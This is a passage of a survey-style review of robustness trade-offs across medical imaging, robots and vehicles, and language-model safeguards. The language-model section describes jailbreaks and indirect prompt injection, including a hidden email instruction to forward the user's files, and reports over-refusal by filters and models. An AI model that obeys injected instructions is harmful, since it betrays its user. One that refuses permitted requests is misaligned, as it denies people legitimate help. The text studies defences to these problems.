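Barely visible changes caused severe errors in three of the MRI networks. In one of them, a change too small to see produced false features that a doctor could not easily dismiss as errors. For the second test, Antun and colleagues added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. One CT network erased them completely, as might be expected, since it was trained only on pictures of ellipses. Two of the MRI networks most sensitive to tiny changes preserved these details well, although their training data contained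 no such symbols. Antun and colleagues observed that networks stable in one test tended to be unstable in the other. They tested only six networks, but this is the pattern one would expect if the same sensitivity makes a network respond to both real details and noise.

The third test revealed a simpler reliability problem. Three of the networks produced worse images when they received more measurements, because they had adapted to one sampling pattern. A hospital that let its staff change the scan settings might need a separate network for each setting.

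### The reply: train with noise and attack both methods

Antun and colleagues compared the networks with classical methods, but designed changes only against the networks. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, argued that a fair test has to attack each method separately. They trained more than 25 networks and searched for the measurement errors of a given size that would most damage each network, then did the same for a classical method, total-variation minimisation. In every task, including reconstruction of real knee scans, they found networks that were at least as robust as the classical method, though they did not claim that every network is stable.

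Genzel and colleagues made some of the networks more robust by adding fresh random noise to the measurements during training. Developers usually make training data by deleting some of the measurements from a complete scan, so the rest fit the target image perfectly. A network trained on such data can learn to rely on tiny details in the measurements. In a test on handwritten digits, a network trained without added noise broke down when the attack reached about 15% of the size of the measurements, while the same network trained with noise did not. Genzel and colleagues suggest that a lack of noise may have caused the instability that Antun and colleagues found, although at least one of those unstable networks had trained on noisy measurements. Training with random noise does little to protect image classifiers, but reconstruction may be different because it has no decision boundary at which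 a slight change flips the answer.

Their results are consistent with the bound, which is strict only for details that the measurements barely capture. A network can produce better images than a classical method without recovering those details, for example by learning the usual shape of a knee. The choice of measurements also affected robustness. For both the network and the classical method, a pattern of straight lines through the centre of the frequency space gave more robust images than a pattern of parallel lines, even though it covered 17% of the frequencies rather than 23%.

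The average error that Genzel and colleagues measured can hide what matters to a doctor, as they acknowledge. Suppose a false lesion covers 25 of the 102,400 pixels in a knee image and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5. The root-mean-square error over the whole image is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{25/102{,}400} \approx 0.008$$

which is the same as if every pixel were wrong by less than 1%. The kind of error also differed between methods. Under a strong attack, total-variation minimisation blurred the knee like an oil painting, while a network kept the image sharp but added tiny vessel-like structures in the outer fat. A doctor can see that a blurred image is unreliable, but a sharp false vessel looks real.

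Later studies have not settled the dispute. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* cites work by Darestani and colleagues in which the networks were more robust than classical methods. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) found in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* that two widely used networks were highly sensitive to attack. They tried to make the networks add a short white line that was not in the original scan, without changing the rest of the image. Their attacks changed the rough, unprocessed images by 1% to 2% on average but the finished reconstructions by 10% to 76%.

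At the upper end, the attack must have distorted much more than a short line, so a doctor might well notice it. Buğday and colleagues also infer that the attack succeeded because its objective reached about 10⁻⁸, but this is weak evidence because the pixel values in these data are so small. They did not attack a classical method, so their results do not address Genzel and colleagues' main objection. They suggest adversarial training as a remedy. Under the bound, this could remove unnecessary sensitivity, but making a network smoother than the measurements allow would also remove faint lesions.

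### False details without an attacker

Genzel and colleagues note that medical imaging typically has no adversary, so a reconstruction network's ordinary mistakes probably matter more than attacks on it. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of faster brain scans that used the network Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the faster scans, and some looked like signs of disease. The faster scans also used fewer measurements, so the network may not have caused all of these artefacts.

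*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review, warns that excessive smoothing can make healthy prostate tissue resemble a known sign of cancer and can also hide subtle findings near the edge of the gland.

Iagaru and colleagues proved that a reconstruction method can produce false small details because it is too stable. If several realistic images fit nearly the same measurements, a very stable method gives nearly the same answer for all of them, so any detail it shows will be false for some patients. Stability protects against sudden changes in the image but doesn't prevent these false details.

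They also developed a program that estimates how much two realistic images can differ when both fit the same measurement. If two such images differ by 1, any reconstruction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The doctor could then order a longer scan. But the program uses a collection of examples to determine what is realistic, so it could underestimate the uncertainty about a rare lesion missing from the collection.

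Doctors can also compare different types of scan. In two brain scans from the clinical study, false spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations, including detailed 3D ones, confirmed there was no lesion.

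## Robots and vehicles: when a safer model drives worse

A robot acts on its model's outputs many times a second, so its safety depends on where those outputs take it as well as on how many are correct. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested how defences against attack change a real robot's behaviour. Normally trained networks drove the robot best, but an attacker could make them crash it.

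### A robot that follows its operator

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner. Its operator switches it on and off with gestures, and while it is on, it follows the operator at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises the gestures from camera images. Another turns each laser scan, a list of 541 distances, into one of seven movements, such as "stay", "forward" or "left backward".

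Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture network on 1,825 pictures, using the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 1 or 2 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. For the following network, they replaced the small neighbourhood around each training example with a whole set of dangerous scans. One such set contains every scan in which three neighbouring rays measure less than 20 cm. The network must never answer any of these scans with a forward movement:

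$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\text{average loss on training data} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{average over sets } D_i \text{ of } \max_{x \in D_i} \mathrm{loss}(\theta,\, x,\, \text{safe answer})\Big]$$

A search for the worst scan in each set might miss it, so the training program passes the whole range of possible distances through the network, layer by layer, and calculates an upper limit on the loss. Once that limit is low enough, no scan in the set can make the robot drive forward. At level 1, a scan counts as dangerous only if three neighbouring rays are short. At level 2, one short ray is enough. Level 3 also covers scans in which the other rays measure up to 4 m instead of 3 m.

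| Network | Clean accuracy | Behaviour in seven test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures, ordinary training | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, budget 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, budget 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Following, ordinary training | 84.7% | 7 scenarios completed |
| Following, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 scenarios completed |
| Following, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 scenarios completed |
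| Following, level 3 | 53.2% | none completed |

The count of misread gestures includes only those that wrongly switched the robot on or off. An attacker could make the ordinary following network drive the robot forward when a large object is 10 cm ahead. The guarantee prevents this at levels 1 to 3.

The gesture results are weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Lechner and colleagues used a one-step attack and trained only the last few layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, so any fragile features in the earlier layers remained. The network lost clean accuracy and was still not secure, classifying only 52.0% of its own training images correctly under attack with a budget of 1 and 32.5% with a budget of 2.

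### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is a wrong answer to one input when the model answers all similar inputs correctly. For example, the robot misreads a single camera frame as the "on" gesture and sets off while its operator is standing still. A systematic error affects every input, as when a controller always steers five degrees too far left. A conditional error occurs only in certain situations. The networks trained for the following task at levels 1 and 2 failed only while driving forward, close to the scans that the guarantee covers, and both failed around boxes and in a narrow hallway.

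The gesture network's errors were spread across the scenarios, so Lechner and colleagues classified them as transient. The researchers gave no example of a systematic error from the experiments.

Average accuracy doesn't show these differences. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second for five minutes and gets 99% of them right, so 30 of its 3,000 decisions are wrong. If the following network makes one error every ten seconds, the robot hardly swerves before the next correct decision. If it makes all 30 in a row in a doorway, the robot steers wrongly for three seconds and hits the frame. For the gesture network, scattered errors are worse, because 30 isolated misreadings could switch the robot on or off 30 times, while 30 identical ones in a row switch it only once.

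The paper also includes a proof intended to show that training with sets of dangerous inputs tends to cause conditional errors. Training stops when the worst loss inside the sets falls below a threshold, and the proof assumes that the average loss on the training data stays above that threshold. This implies that errors are larger outside the sets than inside, but not that errors outside the sets are larger than they would have been after ordinary training.

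### Did later training methods solve the problem?

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to see whether newer methods would help. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, different training settings and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs both the network's parameters and its inputs during training.

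In one task, a network steered a simulated car using camera images. Each network trained on images from summer and winter, then drove 100 test runs each in summer, in winter, in autumn and at night. Most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No network given adversarial training with a large attack budget drove safely, although the larger network and the transformer crashed less often than the small one. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, so resistance to small pixel changes did not carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

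The results for gestures were better. The table compares clean accuracy on newly recorded pictures with robust accuracy at a budget of 8.

| Gesture network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Small transformer, ordinary training | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer, ordinary training | 85.9% | 20.8% |
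| Large transformer, adversarial training with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude. Their own best network does not fit that conclusion, since it is about five points less accurate than the best ordinary one and far more robust. But they measured its robust accuracy with a weaker attack than AutoAttack and on pictures recorded together with the training data, so it would probably be lower on the new recordings. They also did not test this network on the robot.

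For the laser scanner, larger networks gained only a few percentage points. The best network with a safety guarantee reached 78.7%, compared with 85.7% for the best without one. Earlier tests on the robot suggested that it needs more than 80% to drive acceptably.

### Why steering is harder than classifying

Unlike a classifier's mistake, a steering mistake affects the next input, because it moves the car and so changes what the camera records. The controller then has to correct the result of its own error.

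Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller measures this offset with an error e and steers back by a fraction k of the reading, while wind pushes the car sideways by w:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,(x_t + e_t) + w$$

The fraction k is the feedback gain. It is also the controller's Lipschitz constant, so a smoother controller has a lower gain.

| | Gain 0.2 | Gain 0.8 |
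|---|---|---|
| One reading is wrong by 0.5 m | Car moves 0.1 m off centre | Car moves 0.4 m off centre |
| Wind pushes the car 0.1 m per step | Car settles 0.5 m off centre | Car settles 0.125 m off centre |
| Car starts 1 m off centre, and each correction uses a reading two steps old | Car returns, overshooting by 0.04 m | Car overshoots by 1.56 m, then by 2.15 m the other way, and keeps swinging wider |

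The low gain is better when a reading is briefly wrong or a correction comes late, but it lets the car drift in the wind. A bend in the road acts much like a steady wind, so a car would run wide if its network responded too weakly to the camera image. This could explain some of the crashes in the simulated drives, though Lechner and colleagues counted crashes and did not measure how strongly the networks steered.

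A low gain also gives little protection against an attack that lasts. A printed pattern beside the road can stay in view for ten steps. If it keeps the reading wrong by 0.5 m for that long and there is no wind, the car with a gain of 0.2 ends up 0.45 m off centre, almost as far as the car with a gain of 0.8.

A robot can also respond too strongly to its sensors. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) describes how sensor noise makes a robot's movements jittery, which in the worst case can break the robot. One remedy is to penalise large changes in the robot's action between neighbouring states, but different situations need different limits on those changes, and nobody knows all the right limits in advance.

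Control theorists have worked out when making a controller robust does little harm to its ordinary performance. For linear systems, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) proves an upper limit on how much worse a robust controller performs in ordinary conditions. The limit doubles when a standard measure of the controller's influence over the least responsive part of the system is halved. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) adds that the trade-off gets worse when sensors reveal less about the system, as when a controller has to balance a pole while seeing only one point on it.

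*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small errors in copying an expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert's control is smooth and the system is stable. This applies to every learning method that produces simple, smooth policies. When a model learns by copying a human driver, a small loss of accuracy on single decisions can therefore become a large error by the end of a drive.

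Adversarial training can still help a robot when the attacks suit the task. *Keep on Going* (2025) reports that adversarial training made humanoid robots' movements more robust than training with random disturbances did. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training program adjusts the strength of each attack so that the robot can still do well at its task. The resulting policies withstood a wide range of disturbances while keeping their normal performance, and did so better than policies trained with a fixed limit on attack strength.

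### Altered signs and printed clothes

A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, just as a person wearing a printed T-shirt that hides them from a self-driving car is still a person. Developers can therefore add pictures of altered signs to the training data with their original labels.

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained a model to classify German traffic signs into 43 classes despite adversarial patches. The attacker could replace a square covering 6.25% of the picture with any pattern but had to leave the centre visible. During training, the program searched for both the worst pattern and a damaging position for it. The error rate under attack fell from 98.8% to 10.4%, and the error rate on unaltered signs went from 2.7% to 2.4%. Rao and colleagues suggest that pictures with patches differ so much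 from clean ones that training on them hardly affects accuracy on clean pictures.

The error rate under attack depends heavily on which examples are added to training. Training with random patterns instead of adversarial ones left it at 79.9%. Training with adversarial patterns in one fixed position left it at 93.9% when the attacker could move the pattern.

*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes changing the signs themselves as a defence. In its tests on synthetic signs, adversarially trained models came within 7 percentage points of the clean accuracy of ordinary ones.

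*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested defences physically by filming two people turning in circles in shirts and trousers printed with patterns designed to hide them from person detectors. Clothes designed against an undefended detector hid the wearer from it in 96.09% of frames. They hid the wearer from an adversarially trained detector in only 5.47% of frames, although its developers had trained it on faint changes to every pixel rather than on clothes. But clothes designed against that detector hid the wearer from it in 76.56% of frames. One set of clothes designed against three detectors succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against each of the nine defences in the study.

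The adversarially trained detector did not lose ordinary accuracy in this study. On people in randomly patterned clothes, its average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 93.72%, compared with 88.52% for the undefended detector. A defence that finds suspicious patches and cuts them out scored only 48.46%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a similar defence tended to mistake people for patches, a likely reason for such losses. Zhang and colleagues knew of no detector trained specifically against physical attacks, so their results do not show how well training on adversarial clothes would work.

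### Road signs and commercial cars

Attacks that work on a network alone may fail against a complete car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four commercial car models past stop signs and speed-limit signs altered to make them undetectable. They designed the alterations on public models because the cars' own software is secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detector, succeeded every time. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, so the success rates could differ on a real road.

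Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it was visible for one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are five such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it hides the sign only 59% of the time. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because the car has to detect a fake only once. A fake with an independent 20% chance of being detected at each of five moments succeeds 67% of the time.

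Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed. Their results give this limited support, since the car they fooled has a memory and the car without one resisted every attack.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are easy to disrupt. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch 18 cm wide reduced a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition.

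*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence that retrains only the part of the model that processes images. That part learns to represent an image with a patch the way the original model represents the same image without the patch, and to keep its representations of clean images unchanged.

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this defence in simulation, with 500 attempts per condition and patches in both cameras' views.

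| | Short tasks, undefended | Short tasks, defended | Long tasks, undefended | Long tasks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a patch | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Success with patches designed against the undefended model | 22.2% | 96.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Success with patches designed against the model tested | 22.2% | 85.4% | 10.0% | 43.8% |

Without a patch, the defended model fails four more times in 500 attempts on the short tasks and three more on the long ones, which could be chance. The defence protects much less on long tasks when the attacker designs the patches against the defended model. The protection also depends on the kind of patch. Another model with the same defence succeeded in 60.4% of attempts against the patches it had trained on, but in only 2.8% against patches designed to draw its attention away from the objects it should handle.

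Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to keep its attention where an undisturbed copy would direct it. On a real robot arm, this raised average success under attention-grabbing patches from 23.0% to 65.0%, which is still far from secure. In simulation, it preserved performance when no patch was present.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and clean its camera images. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes small edits to the image and tracks how the model's attention shifts in order to find and treat the patch as the robot moves. This raised success under attack from 0% to 70.0% on one set of simulated tasks. Unlike retraining, cleaning each image adds work while the robot is running, which can delay its response. In the steering example, a delay of two steps was enough to make the car with the higher gain swing out of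 control.

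## Language models: blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is reliable if it helps people with legitimate requests, and secure if attackers can't get it to do something harmful. An attacker may write a jailbreak, a request designed to get around the model's safeguards, or hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else. Defences against both attacks can interfere with harmless work. The best-measured side effect is over-refusal, in which the model or a filter around it refuses a harmless request.

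### Why a filter needs a threshold

Developers often screen requests and answers with a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. They block any text that scores above a threshold. No threshold separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, because a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask nearly the same question. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

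Attacks are rare, so even a small error rate affects many innocent users. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless requests. For each attack it stops, the number of harmless requests it blocks is

$$\frac{0.004 \times 9{,}999}{0.95 \times 1} \approx 42$$

Catching the last few attacks requires blocking many more harmless requests. If the scores of harmless requests and attacks follow bell curves of equal width, lowering this filter's threshold until it catches 99% of attacks raises the share of harmless requests it blocks from 0.4% to 2.4%. It then blocks nearly 250 harmless requests for each attack it stops. That may be acceptable if the attacks could help someone build a weapon, but not if they would only produce a rude poem.

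The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged request. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after answering. With false alarms on 1% of conversations, the system flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. These false alarms come after the answer, so they mainly create work for reviewers, whereas a filter that refused 1% of harmless requests would annoy many users.

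### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters designed to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

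A language model without safety training writes training examples, which consist of requests and answers for each allowed and forbidden category. A program then translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks, and the developers add ordinary harmless text to limit false alarms. The altered examples serve the same purpose as the altered pictures in adversarial training, but the developers don't use a gradient search to find the worst one.

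One classifier is trained to detect harmful requests and another to detect harmful answers. The answer classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, so users can read the answer while the model is still writing it. The system stops the answer the first time this estimate passes the threshold.

Sharma and colleagues built their first version for security and accepted a high rate of false alarms. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the filter refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it useless in practice.

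For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed content and varied the training examples more. They also tested many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed false alarms to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn conversations. The new filter cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

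The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. It applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with the broader rules from the first version, the false-alarm rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. False alarms rose more than average on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher would meet more refusals than most people.

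Some improvements avoided the trade-off. At the same false-alarm rate, larger classifiers and those trained on more data caught more attacks. Similarly, extra training images and larger networks improved both kinds of accuracy in image recognition.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates each answer together with the request. An answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in context, or the reverse. This "exchange classifier" needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so they added a first classifier that uses less computation and passes only suspicious cases to the exchange classifier.

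The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal signals that Claude already computes. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They train the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier. The system blocks 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage clears about 99 of every 100 exchanges it receives.

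The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden questions. The refusal rates include refusals of any real attacks in the traffic.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
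| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to a final 0.05%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design lowered the rate by about a third. Different thresholds probably explain much of the rest.

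The saving in computation is much clearer. If the older filter added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, a filter that needs 3.5% as much computation as the older one adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%.

The evidence for better security is weaker because the testers found few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also used different questions and rewards. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden questions, against the two-stage system without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

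Google has developed a similar system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which a probe decides the clear cases and a language model judges those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which uses more computation.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that it knew would block many harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin", meaning that a request about cybersecurity has to look clearly safe to get through. At first, the company blocked almost all requests about biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest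 in biology.

To make false alarms less harmful, the system passed blocked requests to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity, so people who chose it for those subjects were in effect using the older model. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

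After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, the company rewrote the biology rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained that classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent there. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity.

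Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on dangerous content, but its announcement doesn't include a figure for missed attacks to compare with the 85%. A more precise classifier and a more lenient threshold would both reduce fallbacks, but the more lenient threshold would also weaken security.

A more capable model may also need a stricter filter, because an attacker gains more from each successful attack. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next release, notes that Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again as the model's abilities grew. Even so, false alarms were less of a problem than at Fable 5's launch.

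Developers can set different thresholds for different users. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If 1 request in 100 from such a group is an attack, the filter in the earlier example blocks only about two harmless requests for every five attacks it stops. The extra refusals then affect a small group, including anyone the developer has flagged by mistake.

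Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards against its use in developing advanced AI models, so users could not see when these took effect. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But a user who does not know that an answer has been made worse cannot judge how far to trust it and has no reason to look for help elsewhere. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible within days.

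### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 of them, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. It also has 200 similar requests that a model should refuse, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), has about 80,000 harmless requests written by language models, including a harder set of about 1,000. On both tests, the over-refusal score is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

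These scores do not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests in everyday use, since few people ask such borderline questions. Sharma and colleagues therefore allowed their filter up to 5 percentage points more false alarms on OR-Bench, ten times the limit for ordinary multi-turn conversations. XSTest is also too small to measure very low refusal rates. A model that wrongly refuses 1 in 2,000 such requests would refuse none of its 250 harmless requests 88% of the time.

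Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models show different combinations of security and over-refusal. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In general safety tests, it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled most harmful requests safely and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Improving security therefore doesn't always increase over-refusal, although a developer who improves one may still worsen the other.

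### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to search the web, send email or edit files. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. A filter on the user's requests does not stop it, because the user's request is harmless.

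One defence is to train the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Developers add such documents to the training data and reward the model for completing the user's task anyway. This resembles adversarial training for images, but the attacker can write any text, so developers cannot limit their search for attacks to small perturbations.

Training can also teach the model to ignore instructions it should follow. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a manager's email, the agent has to follow the instructions in that email. The same words in a stranger's email could be an attack, so the model has to judge who wrote the text and what the user wanted.

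The success of this defence depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without those safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. But a success rate of 57.1% is far too high for an agent that can spend its user's money.

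Newer models are more robust. Anthropic reported a clear improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and reviews of the reports on Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also describe progress. These comparisons don't show how much training for robustness reduces ordinary usefulness, because each new model is also more capable than the last for other reasons.

The alternative is to limit what untrusted text can make the agent do, even if it fools the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how a system called CaMeL does this with two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts information from the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

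Suppose a user asks the agent to find the meeting time in Anna's latest email and add it to the calendar. The plan has three steps: open the email, extract the time, and create a calendar entry. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files, the agent does not follow it, because the plan has no step for sending files and the model that reads the email cannot add one.

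The main test of such systems is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the data contain hidden instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks, but the agent's failure rate was 44% higher (23% compared with 16%).

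*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares CaMeL with three simpler defences: giving the agent only the tools it needs, marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and repeating the user's request after that text. CaMeL was substantially more secure than all three, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. According to the paper, that loss should shrink as language models get better at planning and writing code.

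Better planning cannot remove all of the loss. If the user asks the agent to do whatever Anna's email requests, nobody can write the full plan before reading the email. The agent has to refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or let untrusted text influence its actions. The rules also protect the agent's actions better than the accuracy of its information. If the hidden text makes the second model report the wrong meeting time, the program will put that time in the calendar, because the user asked it to add an entry.

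## Fairness, privacy and openness: other properties that robustness affects

Besides changing a model's accuracy and confidence, adversarial training can concentrate the model's mistakes on some groups and make it reveal more about the people whose data it learned from. It also makes image networks easier for people to understand. Some of these effects follow from robustness itself, while others come from the training methods and shrink as those methods improve.

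### Unequal losses between classes

Defending an image network lowers its clean accuracy by several points on average, but by far more for some classes of picture than for others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. Every class has the same number of pictures, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences between classes. The table gives the percentage of pictures the network misclassified, with an attack budget of 8/255.

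| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

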